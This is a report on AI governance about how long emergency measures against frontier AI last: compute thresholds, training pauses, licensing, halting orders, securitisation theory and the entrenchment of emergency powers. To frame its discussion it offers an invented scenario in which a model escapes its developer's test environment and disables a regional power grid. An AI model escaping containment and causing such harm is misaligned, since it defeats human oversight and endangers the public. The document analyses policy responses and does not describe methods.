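# How long emergency measures against frontier AI risk can last

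## What an emergency measure is, and what it means for one to last

An emergency measure against frontier AI is a restriction on the most capable AI models that a government or company imposes quickly, outside or ahead of the ordinary rules, because of an urgent danger. It may stop a developer from training a model, releasing it, or using it at all. Until recently such measures were mostly proposals in open letters. In June 2026, US export controls led the AI company Anthropic to cut off all its customers from two models for more than two weeks, Tom's Hardware reported. Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would give officials a standing power to halt a model. Once imposed, a measure may not last, because companies can sue or lobby, rivals can catch up, and presidents leave office.

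### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. A developer makes one by running text and other data through a vast set of numbers, called parameters, and adjusting those numbers until the output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, not the speed at which they are performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this distinction and calculates that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A common legal threshold is 10^26 operations, which no developer would reach by accident. It equals roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or ten thousand A100s running at their rated speed for a year, and real training runs are slower than that.

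Legislators would prefer to regulate models by how dangerous they are, but they can't measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet. They can instead set a threshold for the compute used to train it. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, and the firm that rents out the chips can check it without seeing any trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so universities and small companies fall below the threshold. Most importantly, compute is loosely correlated with ability. Researchers have found that models make predictably fewer errors as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws.

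Two thresholds for training compute have set the pattern, and Ansari (2026) lists both in *Beyond Training*. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties above 10^26. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, and at that rate the industry gets from the first threshold to the second in about twenty months. Other thresholds are set in dollars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a state bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have set the threshold at $100 million in training cost. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more operations, so the compute needed to reach a dollar threshold rises over time.

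Which training counts toward the compute total also matters. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and developers repeat it many times. Developers have since begun to use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward after its main training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, counts both the main run and later training.

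A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions distillation, in which a developer uses a model trained with more compute to help train one with less, so that the new model has comparable abilities but falls below the threshold. A developer can also use less compute in training and let the finished model compute for longer on each question. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference this way. He offers these figures as an illustration and did not measure them, so the factor of a hundred is not a reliable estimate. There is little dispute, though, that the training compute needed for a given ability can fall, and none of the thresholds he lists covers computation at the time of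 use.

Heim and Koessler knew of the problem and still defended thresholds as a first filter, which officials use to choose which models to examine before deciding what to do about them on the basis of closer tests. That defence works well for a reporting duty, where the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some paperwork. It is weaker for a halt, where the same mistake means losing a whole training run. Heim and Koessler do allow precautionary restrictions based on compute alone, provided that officials can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

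### Licences, pauses and halting orders

Under compute licensing, a developer needs official permission to train or release any model above a threshold. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and compare it with three American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from the laboratory through trials to the market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. In each case, the company must first show that its product is safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes limiting access to the newest chips to developers who submit to oversight. Mark and Scher present licensing as a way to prevent an emergency well in advance. It is relevant here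 because a government might introduce it during a crisis, and because a temporary halt could turn into a licensing system.

A training pause stops the training of a whole class of models, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The best-known call for one is the 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to stop for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if they would not (quoted in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Neither happened. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sets a condition instead of a date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) says the bill's pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal regulator is operating and has rules for reviewing models. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) gives the trigger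 as 10^25 operations. In Wilkins' reading, the bill would then work much like a permit system, with a threshold that officials can adjust (*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). One law can therefore contain both a pause and a licensing regime, with the pause lasting until the licensing regime is ready.

A halting order is much narrower than a pause because it tells one developer to stop developing, releasing or using one particular model. The official who signs it needs evidence about that model, whereas a pause needs only a general case about the class. Halting orders are usually designed to be short. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a fresh finding of danger, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section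 Summary* (2026). An order can also be partial. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a rival bill in which officials could begin by limiting access or computing power and order a shutdown only if necessary.

Finally, a company can pause by itself, without a statute or a finding. It knows more about its own model than any official does, but it can also resume whenever it likes. Sanders's office quotes two heads of AI companies whose support was conditional. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was for trying to slow down if other countries did.

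### Who can act, and how fast

A company can stop a training run within the day. The executive branch can be nearly as quick, but only where an existing statute fits. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and a sponsor of the bill that Anadolu describes, complains that in June the government had to improvise with a trade instrument not designed for AI emergencies. Otherwise, a president can do little more than ask companies to cooperate. The executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed the same month set up a voluntary vetting scheme, according to *AI Legislative Status*, an advisory from the law firm Buchanan.

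A legislature can do far more but takes far longer. Mark and Scher conclude that general licensing of AI in the United States needs a new act of Congress, because courts expect an agency to point to clear authority for a step that large. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that eleven bills had cleared a House committee in July but none had come to a vote of the full House. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in late July, was still waiting for a hearing. By early December, lawmakers had not agreed even on the core ideas a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

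A court can order a company to stop something, sometimes within days, but only when somebody brings a case and can point to a law or a legal duty. More often, courts decide whether a measure that someone else has imposed may stand. Those who can act within a week tend to have the weakest legal basis for doing so, while the body with the strongest may need a year or more.

### Three tests and five outcomes

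In this report, an emergency measure lasts as long as three conditions hold. It must still be in force, meaning no court has blocked it and no official has lifted it. It must be enforced, meaning inspectors check for compliance and violators are penalized. And it must still serve its original purpose. The last condition is the hardest for outsiders to judge, but it is easier when officials had to put in writing at the start what the measure was for and when it should end.

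An invented case shows how an emergency measure can fail. Suppose that a model breaks out of a developer's test environment and knocks out a regional power grid for a day. On 1 March the President orders a six-month halt to training models with more than 10^26 operations anywhere in the United States. The stated purpose is to give government scientists time to find out how the model escaped and to write a safety test that later models must pass. Five outcomes are then possible.

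- *Struck down.* A developer sues. In April a federal judge doubts that any statute gives the President this power and grants a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the halt while the case goes on. If the government wins its appeal in November, the six months are long over.
- *Withdrawn.* No judge steps in, but in May a laboratory abroad announces a strong new model, share prices fall, and the President lifts the order with the safety test half written.
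- *Weakened in practice.* The order stays on the books until 1 September. The department in charge has a dozen inspectors, however, and it exempts every training run that was under way in February. Developers without an exemption stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and let their models compute longer in use.
- *Turned to another purpose.* The inspectors are numerous and strict. But by July the department is handing out exemptions to companies that give the intelligence services early access to their models, and nobody is working on the test any more.
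- *Converted into permanent law.* In August Congress passes a licensing statute with the same 10^26 line, and makes the new safety test the condition for a licence.

A halt loses its legal force if a court strikes it down or the government withdraws it. If it is weakened, it remains law but is no longer enforced. If its purpose changes, it can remain both in force and enforced, so the change is easy to miss in a list of current laws. Conversion into a permanent statute is the only one of the five outcomes that can count as success, and even then it is uncertain whether the new statute will be enforced and keep the halt's original purpose. The outcomes can also overlap. A weak halt may be easier to make permanent than a strict one, because companies have little reason to fight a halt full of exemptions.

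The list leaves out the case where a measure ends as planned. The scientists finish their test in August, the order expires on 1 September as scheduled, and training resumes under better safeguards. That halt lasted as long as intended, so durability should be judged against a measure's own term or condition rather than by how many months it was in force.

### Durability is not merit

Whether a measure lasts is a separate question from whether it should have lasted. Heim and Koessler accept that some models above a threshold may pose little danger and some below it may pose a great deal. A halt whose threshold stayed at 10^26 for a decade could remain in force and be enforced every year while it held up harmless products and missed dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act gives a small example of how this might happen. The responsible official may raise the compute threshold, taking efficiency gains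 into account, but the text gives no matching power to lower it. Yet Heim and Koessler see better efficiency as a reason to consider lowering a threshold.

A short measure, on the other hand, may have succeeded. If the scientists in the invented case had found and fixed the fault by May, the President would have been right to lift the order then, and the public record would show the same date as in the version where he gave way to the markets. We can distinguish the two cases only by knowing whether the danger remained on that day.

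People who agree on the danger can still want measures of very different lengths. AP quotes Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to all frontier development, as saying that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law. A pause for that purpose has to last until the law is in place. Sanders and Casar also want a temporary pause, but they would combine it with a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Letting that ban expire at any point would defeat its purpose.

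### Four views of what to expect

According to securitisation theory, from the study of international security, leaders make exceptional measures possible by persuading an audience that something's survival is threatened, so support for a measure depends on that audience's continued acceptance. On the entrenchment view, governments keep much of the power they gain in a crisis after it has passed. On the reversal view, fear fades while the burdens remain, and opponents soon undo what was done in haste. Others argue that a measure lasts if it leaves behind a coalition of companies, agencies or voters who gain from it and will fight to keep it.

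The views differ most on what happens once the public is no longer frightened. On the entrenchment view, officials and routines sustain the measure by then, while on the reversal view almost nothing does. Securitisation theory focuses on whether leaders can keep their audience persuaded. On the coalition view, public fear matters less than who has come to depend on the measure, which legislators can partly determine when they draft the law.

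## Securitisation theory: how a danger comes to justify exceptional measures

Securitisation theory mostly explains how exceptional measures begin. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who with their colleagues are known as the Copenhagen School, set out its standard version in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their view, an issue, however dangerous, becomes a matter of security only when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival and other people accept the claim. Those people may be wrong to accept it. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that acceptance shows only that the speaker was persuasive.

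### From a claim to a measure

In the earlier invented case, where a model knocks out a regional power grid, the President goes on television. The school calls him the securitising actor. He names something that needs protection, which the school calls the referent object. This is usually the state, but it can be an economy, a people or the human species. He says that it may not survive, that there is little time, and that the way out is a six-month halt to large training runs.

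So far this is only a securitising move. It becomes a securitisation if an audience accepts it. The audience that counts is whoever can grant or refuse what the President wants, which could be Congress, the public or the heads of a few agencies, depending on the measure. Once that audience accepts the move, the government can do things that normal politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or stopping a lawful business without the usual hearings.

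Later the issue may return to normal politics, where officials weigh it against other priorities and opponents can bargain over it. The school calls this desecuritisation and generally prefers it, because an emergency cuts debate short and, as Wæver warned, governments can use emergencies to expand their power. But the return isn't guaranteed, because if a threat persists, people may come to treat it as urgent without hearing the argument again. In the 1998 book's example, saying "dikes" in the Netherlands is enough to convey urgency.

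Desecuritisation takes an issue out of emergency politics, but it doesn't necessarily lift the restrictions. The restriction disappears if the President ends the halt because scientists have fixed the fault. But if Congress writes the new safety test into a licensing law and argues over the fees every year, developers still need permission to train, even though AI is no longer treated as an emergency. Someone who wants lasting limits on AI may therefore want the emergency to be short.

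Scholars disagree about when a securitisation is complete. In Wæver's early work, saying the word "security" itself creates the emergency, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise. *WMD, WMD, WMD* agrees with two earlier critics that the 1998 book keeps this idea while also describing a process in which acceptance comes after the claim. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, objects that the theory counts a securitisation as successful only when a government adopts extraordinary measures, although many security policies are ordinary. This affects how we classify AI policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat the reporting duty in the 2023 US executive order as normal politics, like the rules for medicines and aircraft. A compulsory halt would be exceptional by any definition.

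### Agreeing on the danger but not on the remedy

In *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, a study of Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Roe (2008) separates two decisions an audience makes when it accepts a securitising move. People agree that something is a security matter in the stage of identification, and agree to the extraordinary means of dealing with it in the stage of mobilisation. The general public could give Tony Blair's government "moral" support on the threat, but Roe argues that Parliament's "formal" support for the means mattered more.

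A person can consistently believe that frontier AI is dangerous and reject a training pause, because she expects foreign laboratories to carry on or prefers compulsory testing. In a legislature of 100 members, 70 might believe that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but 30 of them might want a pause, 25 licensing and 15 tighter export controls. If none of the 70 will settle for a second choice and the other 30 members oppose all three measures, every proposal fails. We should therefore expect widespread alarm about AI without consent to a pause, and polls that ask only whether people are worried don't measure that consent.

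Events since 2023 fit this fairly well. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. The statement named no measure, which partly explains why it was easy to sign. The open letter published two months earlier had called for a pause, but the laboratories kept training. That September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*, the President of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament, but no European pause followed. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who support slowing down only under certain conditions, likewise in effect accept the danger without agreeing to the remedy.

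The identification of AI as an existential threat isn't settled either. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and judged many of the claims in them bold but unsubstantiated. Critics they cite think the subject distracts from present harms, such as the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

Something similar happened with nuclear weapons, over a much longer period. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines why states built the bomb and kept it. Its summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it as one of their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues gave two main reasons: people thought of nuclear war as a worry for the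 distant future, and they thought they could do nothing about it. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a pause gives worried people something definite to ask for.

Roe's distinction comes from a single decision, in which the government asked Parliament for a vote. A president can act under an existing statute without such a vote, as happened with the export controls of June 2026. Because no legislator has then voted for the restriction, none has a vote to defend when companies ask for its removal.

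### Context, routine and risk

Roe drew on Thierry Balzacq, who argued in 2005 that the Copenhagen School treats securitisation too much like a formula that works whenever the right person pronounces it. Balzacq sees it as closer to ordinary persuasion, in which speakers choose images and comparisons to suit what a particular audience already fears, and the result depends on circumstances and on the speaker's power. If he is right, a speech on AI that fails in calm times could succeed in the week after a blackout. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence, makes a different argument, that abstract threats are easier to securitise because nobody has direct experience with which to judge the claim. That may be true of the danger, but it seems much less likely to be true of a halt to development, because developers and investors know very well what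 it would cost them.

Didier Bigo, who studied migration and border control, thinks the school pays too much attention to speeches. Police officers, customs officials and database managers can make something a security matter through their daily routines, without anyone declaring an emergency. Export-licence reviews and classified testing could make AI a security matter in the same way. Some of this has begun. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that the US Department of Homeland Security has taken up AI through its offices for weapons of mass destruction and for cybersecurity. Even if every call for a pause failed, the government's security role in AI could keep growing.

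Olaf Corry (2012) accepts that language matters but distinguishes threats from risks. A threat is a direct chain of cause and effect leading to harm, and people respond by defending themselves. A risk is a set of conditions that makes some future harm possible, and people respond with precautions such as safety margins and continuous supervision. The claim that a particular model will help someone spread a disease this year describes a threat and supports a halting order. Inspections or licensing are a more natural response to the claim that training ever larger models without tests makes an accident more likely, which describes a risk. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar combines the two approaches, with a pause that leads into regulation.

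### Sears on threats to humanity

Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritisation for cases where the thing that needs protection is larger than a state. In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why governments so often fail to take exceptional action for humanity's survival. The abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972), and AI from 2014 on.

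Sears argues that no world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. In each of them, people who describe a danger to humanity compete with people who describe a danger to the nation. When the national account wins, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology. Sears names three conditions that influence which account wins: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much influence the domestic advocates of each account have, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

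Atomic energy is the clearest case. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some for world government. According to the summary of the 2026 article on the bomb, Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people saw nuclear weapons as a danger to everyone, the institutions that had grown up around them made them hard to give up. The summary describes this as a Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before society understands its harm.

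Three cases are too few to establish much. If each of Sears's conditions can be favourable or unfavourable, there are eight combinations, and three cases can't show which condition made the difference. One case, AI, was still in progress when he wrote. The talks on biological weapons did produce a treaty, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Sears also looked more briefly at other episodes, including the ozone layer, where governments did act. Causes are also hard to tell from results, because a historian who knows that a government built the bomb will be inclined to read its leaders' earlier statements as nationalist.

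The history of biological weapons can even support the opposite lesson. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up their programmes out of national self-interest before they negotiated the convention. The United States stopped its own work to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. Perhaps great powers agree to renounce only what they can do without. If so, a similar agreement on AI would be hard to reach, because both the United States and China expect a great deal from it.

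Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, consider earlier explanations of the failures ad hoc. They look instead at what such warnings imply about time, since calling a threat existential means saying that humanity's time may run out. It is also unclear how far the atomic case applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes models of an AI race that combine features of an arms race and a patent race. In 1946 the American government owned its atomic programme, whereas private companies now build most frontier models and expect to profit from being first.

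Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a more basic objection to Sears's hopes for "humanity". People bear risks and cause them very unequally, and the single label "humanity" hides this. Someone also has to decide what humanity's safety requires, and Hobson and Corry fear that this would be a powerful state or a global security elite, which would present its own interests as everyone's. That suspicion is a practical obstacle to any international pause. A government that is behind in AI has good reason to ask whether a freeze proposed by the leader would protect humanity or the leader's advantage.

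### A threat to the nation or a threat to humanity

Which measures seem reasonable depends heavily on what people see as the danger. If they want to protect the nation from the danger that China builds the most capable systems first, every month of delay at home seems to make that danger worse, and a training pause looks like surrender. They are then likely to support public money for faster development, limits on exporting advanced chips, and secrecy around the best models. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

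If the danger is the model itself, rapid development is harmful wherever it happens, and a halt is the natural response. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an unusually pure example of this view. In its preamble, the parties say they are alarmed that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people" and call for coordinated international action to prevent its creation. Such a halt needs the cooperation of the rivals whom the national account treats as enemies.

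Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, argue that the national account has an advantage because states hold people's loyalty more firmly than humanity does. A state has an obvious outsider to define itself against, and humanity does not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the Trump administration when it asked for comments on its AI plan, and finds that they too had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national survival, it argues, almost any proposal for meaningful regulation looks like a threat to the country. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is similarly bleak about the global level, concluding that fast progress may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction become too severe.

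A national framing can still produce restrictions. A government that fears biological terrorism at home may order developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which also makes other countries safer. A government that fears Chinese theft may force companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which also keeps the weights from criminals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give both examples and conclude that the definition of the threat matters more than whom the measure is meant to protect. A national-security official could therefore support a halting order against one dangerous model, especially if foreigners might get hold of it. A pause on all large training runs is much harder to justify on national-security grounds, because it stops the country's own progress.

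### The case for managing a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend that governments treat AI as a risk to manage within ordinary politics and rely less on exceptional measures. They base this on a study of 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They tagged passages with thirty codes and counted which ones occurred together. The code for regulation appeared with risk 66 times and with threat 7 times. Risk was about three times more common than threat overall, but that does not fully explain the nine-to-one ratio.

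The contrast between individual documents is sharper. Regulation made up 20 percent of the codes in President Biden's 2023 executive order, and militarisation under 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, regulation made up 3 percent of the codes and militarisation 11 percent. The researchers also counted 696 references to China in that report. They acknowledge that some of the contrast reflects the job each body had.

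These counts show which ideas officials wrote about together, but they don't measure how long policies last. The argument that risk management is more durable rests instead on the reasoning that threat language needs a constant sense of crisis and drives rivals apart, whereas a regulator can supervise a risk for decades and other countries can join in. That is plausible, but the next president revoked the executive order that serves as the model of the risk approach, despite its calm language.

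The approach also has a limit. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that a system in which government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above some level of ability would probably need a securitisation first. If they are right, ordinary politics can produce reporting rules but probably not strict licensing, at least at the start. Supporters of strong limits would have to raise the alarm to get the law passed, then let the alarm subside so that officials can administer the law.

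Hobson and Corry worry about risk language for another reason. A threat ends when someone defeats it, but there is always another condition that might make a catastrophe possible. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, which they read as leading to surveillance of the entire planet. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also admit that managing risks can make insecurity seem permanent. A halt justified by risk could therefore be harder to end than one justified by a threat, because nobody could say when the risk was gone.

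### How long an accepted measure lasts

None of this predicts how long a measure will last. The Copenhagen School describes how a measure becomes possible and names a way back to normal politics, but it doesn't specify when an audience will tire of the measure or what would require officials to give it up. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist whose idea of the exception influenced the theory, was interested in who decides on the exception, which doesn't help predict its length either. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, finds that securitisation theory also offers little on how governments turn a threat into policy. All three describe AI as a grave threat yet have built very different rules, so the study uses their institutions to explain the difference.

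Some scholars have extended the theory to cover what happens after measures are adopted. Floyd (2018), in *Collective securitisation in the EU*, notes that James Sperling and Mark Webber expect leaders to keep invoking the threat once measures are in place. That makes sense if a measure needs continuing support. But people can also keep a security practice out of habit. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) describes nuclear deterrence as a dangerous routine that gives states a stable sense of who they are.

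How long an emergency measure lasts probably depends a lot on what happens if nobody acts. A statute with no end date stays in force until a majority repeals it, even if the public stopped being afraid years ago. By contrast, supporters of a final halting order under the FRONTIER Act would have to win the argument for it again every 90 days.

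## The view that emergency powers outlast the emergency

An emergency measure can last a long time even if somebody has to keep renewing it. In November 1979 Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency since, as Little (2025) recounts in *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* On the entrenchment view, this is the usual pattern, because officials find other uses for their emergency powers and few voters ask them to give those powers up. If that is right, a halt to frontier AI might leave many emergency powers in place, though perhaps not the restrictions its supporters wanted.

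### Who decides that an emergency is over

Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He argued that legal rules work only in normal conditions, and that lawmakers can't list every emergency in advance or know what each will require. A constitution can at most name the person who may act, and that person must then judge whether there is an emergency, because no rule can settle the question. His argument implies that the person who decides that an emergency has begun often also decides when it has ended, and may by then be used to the powers.

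The worst example soon followed in Germany. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending basic rights under the emergency article of the Weimar constitution. The Nazi government never lifted it. Schmitt joined the Nazi party that spring, and many scholars who use his analysis today treat it as a warning.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben discusses the decree in *State of Exception* (2003), where he treats the whole Third Reich as a state of exception that lasted twelve years. He also makes the much larger claim that democracies have been moving in the same direction. Since the First World War, in his account, parliaments have let executives govern by decree in one crisis after another, until this became an ordinary way of governing. His claim is hard to test because he doesn't specify how much emergency rule a country needs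 before the exception counts as normal. In early 2020 he accused governments of using the pandemic as a pretext to extend emergency rule. Italy ended its pandemic state of emergency in March 2022.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs made a more testable argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of American government in the twentieth century. He describes a ratchet effect with five stages. Government grows at its normal rate, expands quickly when a crisis comes, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks when it ends, and then resumes normal growth from a higher level than it would otherwise have reached.

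Suppose a department has ten officials who oversee large computing projects and adds one a year. In a crisis it hires ninety more, then cuts the total to forty by the end of the fifth year. Without the crisis it would have had fifteen by then, so the ratchet accounts for the other twenty-five. This fits the theory even though most of the emergency staff have gone.

Higgs proposed several reasons why emergency powers persist. A new agency has employees and clients who want it to continue. A new precedent makes the next intervention easier to defend. When Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933, for example, he relied on a 1917 statute on trading with wartime enemies. People's beliefs also change, since those who have lived under controls no longer find them strange. Higgs gave a lot of weight to beliefs, partly because the depression of the 1890s was severe but led to little growth in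 government. He thought American leaders at the time were too attached to limited government to allow it. So a crisis alone isn't enough to expand government, and an AI emergency would have a bigger lasting effect in a country that already accepted government control of industry.

### Deference, and the limits that politics sets

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think courts and legislatures mostly don't reverse expansions of emergency power, and that judges are right to hold back. *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) defends the long practice of judges deferring to the executive during wars and other emergencies, because judges know less about the danger and a mistaken injunction could get people killed. Legislators can't act fast enough to manage a crisis themselves, so they delegate to the executive. Their 2010 book *The Executive Unbound* goes further and argues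 that politics restrains a modern president more than law does. He has to win elections, keep his party together, and persuade people that he isn't inventing the threat. To be believed about a secret danger, he may have to show his opponents the evidence.

This gives the entrenchment view only partial support, because Posner and Vermeule reject the idea of a ratchet. They ask what mechanism would let power rise in an emergency and then stop it from falling. A legislature that granted a power can take it back, and if it chooses not to, the voters may like the result. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but he thinks the real question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Bradley (2013) describes the opposing worry, that a government may exploit a perceived emergency to ratchet up its power and leave precedents that distort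 the law in normal times.

Political restraint could make a training halt last longer or end sooner. A president with weak statutory authority might keep a halt going if judges deferred and the public trusted him. Once he lost that trust, the companies could get the halt lifted without winning in court.

### What happened at the renewal dates

Congress has tried to make emergencies end. In 1973 a Senate committee found four declared emergencies still in force, including Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933 and Truman's from the Korean War. According to Little, later presidents had used Truman's to get powers for Vietnam. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four. It made each new emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it, and required Congress to consider every six months whether to end it.

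The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains why these safeguards failed. Presidents renewed old emergencies, and Congress almost never held the six-monthly votes. The Act had also let the two chambers end an emergency by simple majority, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling allowed the president to veto their decision. Donald Trump did so in 2019, after both chambers voted to end his emergency at the southern border.

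The number of national emergencies in force rose from four in 1973 to 31 in January 2019, according to Fortune (2019), and 48 by the summer of 2025, according to The Preamble. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026, lists 91 declarations, 47 of which presidents had made or renewed in the previous year. The status of several others is unclear. The oldest still in force is Carter's, concerning Iran. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) extended it for another year, to its forty-seventh anniversary, on the ground that the United States and Iran were still carrying out agreements from January 1981.

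Some of these emergencies have taken on new uses. In 2015 Barack Obama declared one over foreign hacking. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Brennan Center lists among the later amendments to that emergency, used it to seek reports from American cloud companies when foreign customers trained large models. Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but he has renewed the hacking emergency, most recently in March 2026. George W. Bush declared another emergency in August 2001 to keep export controls going because the statute behind them was about to lapse. Congress passed a new export-control statute in 2018, but presidents still renew the emergency.

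The FRONTIER Act's 90-day halting orders would work somewhat like this, since the Secretary of Commerce, not Congress, would decide on each renewal. A bill from Representatives Chip Roy and Steve Cohen, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would change the default for national emergencies so that they end after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend them. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority at each renewal.

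Congress has also kept emergency powers when doing so required a vote, as with the Patriot Act. The act became law six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It set a new expiry date for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records. A 2004 provision on suspects who belong to no known terrorist group was due to expire on the same date. Congress then extended all three repeatedly.

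In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business-records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The three provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate couldn't agree on terms, though investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before then.

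Most of the temporary powers became permanent when Congress first seriously reconsidered them, and the rest took more than eighteen years to lapse. But an approaching expiry date in 2015 meant Congress had to act, and critics used that opportunity to end the most disputed programme.

### Emergency powers in other countries

Nine in ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2016). In *Emergencies* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily. They also found that natural disasters of equal severity killed more people where constitutions gave the executive more advantages. They hadn't expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

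*Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, or about one in seven. Autocracies were more likely to break their constitutions than democracies. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found the reverse during the pandemic, and also found that better rule of law was associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. This counts against the expectation that good institutions prevent abuse. But these studies mainly concern lawfulness, deaths and rights, so they give more support to the fear that governments will misuse emergency powers than to the claim that the powers last.

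### From a halt to a permanent agency

The entrenchment argument, applied to AI, has three premises: a halt needs monitoring of chips and laboratories, the monitoring needs an agency, and the agency and its powers remain after the halt ends.

Some emergency measures need more monitoring than others. A data center looks much the same from the outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so to enforce a training pause, officials would have to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what those chips are running. They would probably have to inspect laboratories as well. An order to halt a model already on sale needs much less monitoring, because customers would notice at once if the model still worked. It would need more if it also barred the developer from using the model privately.

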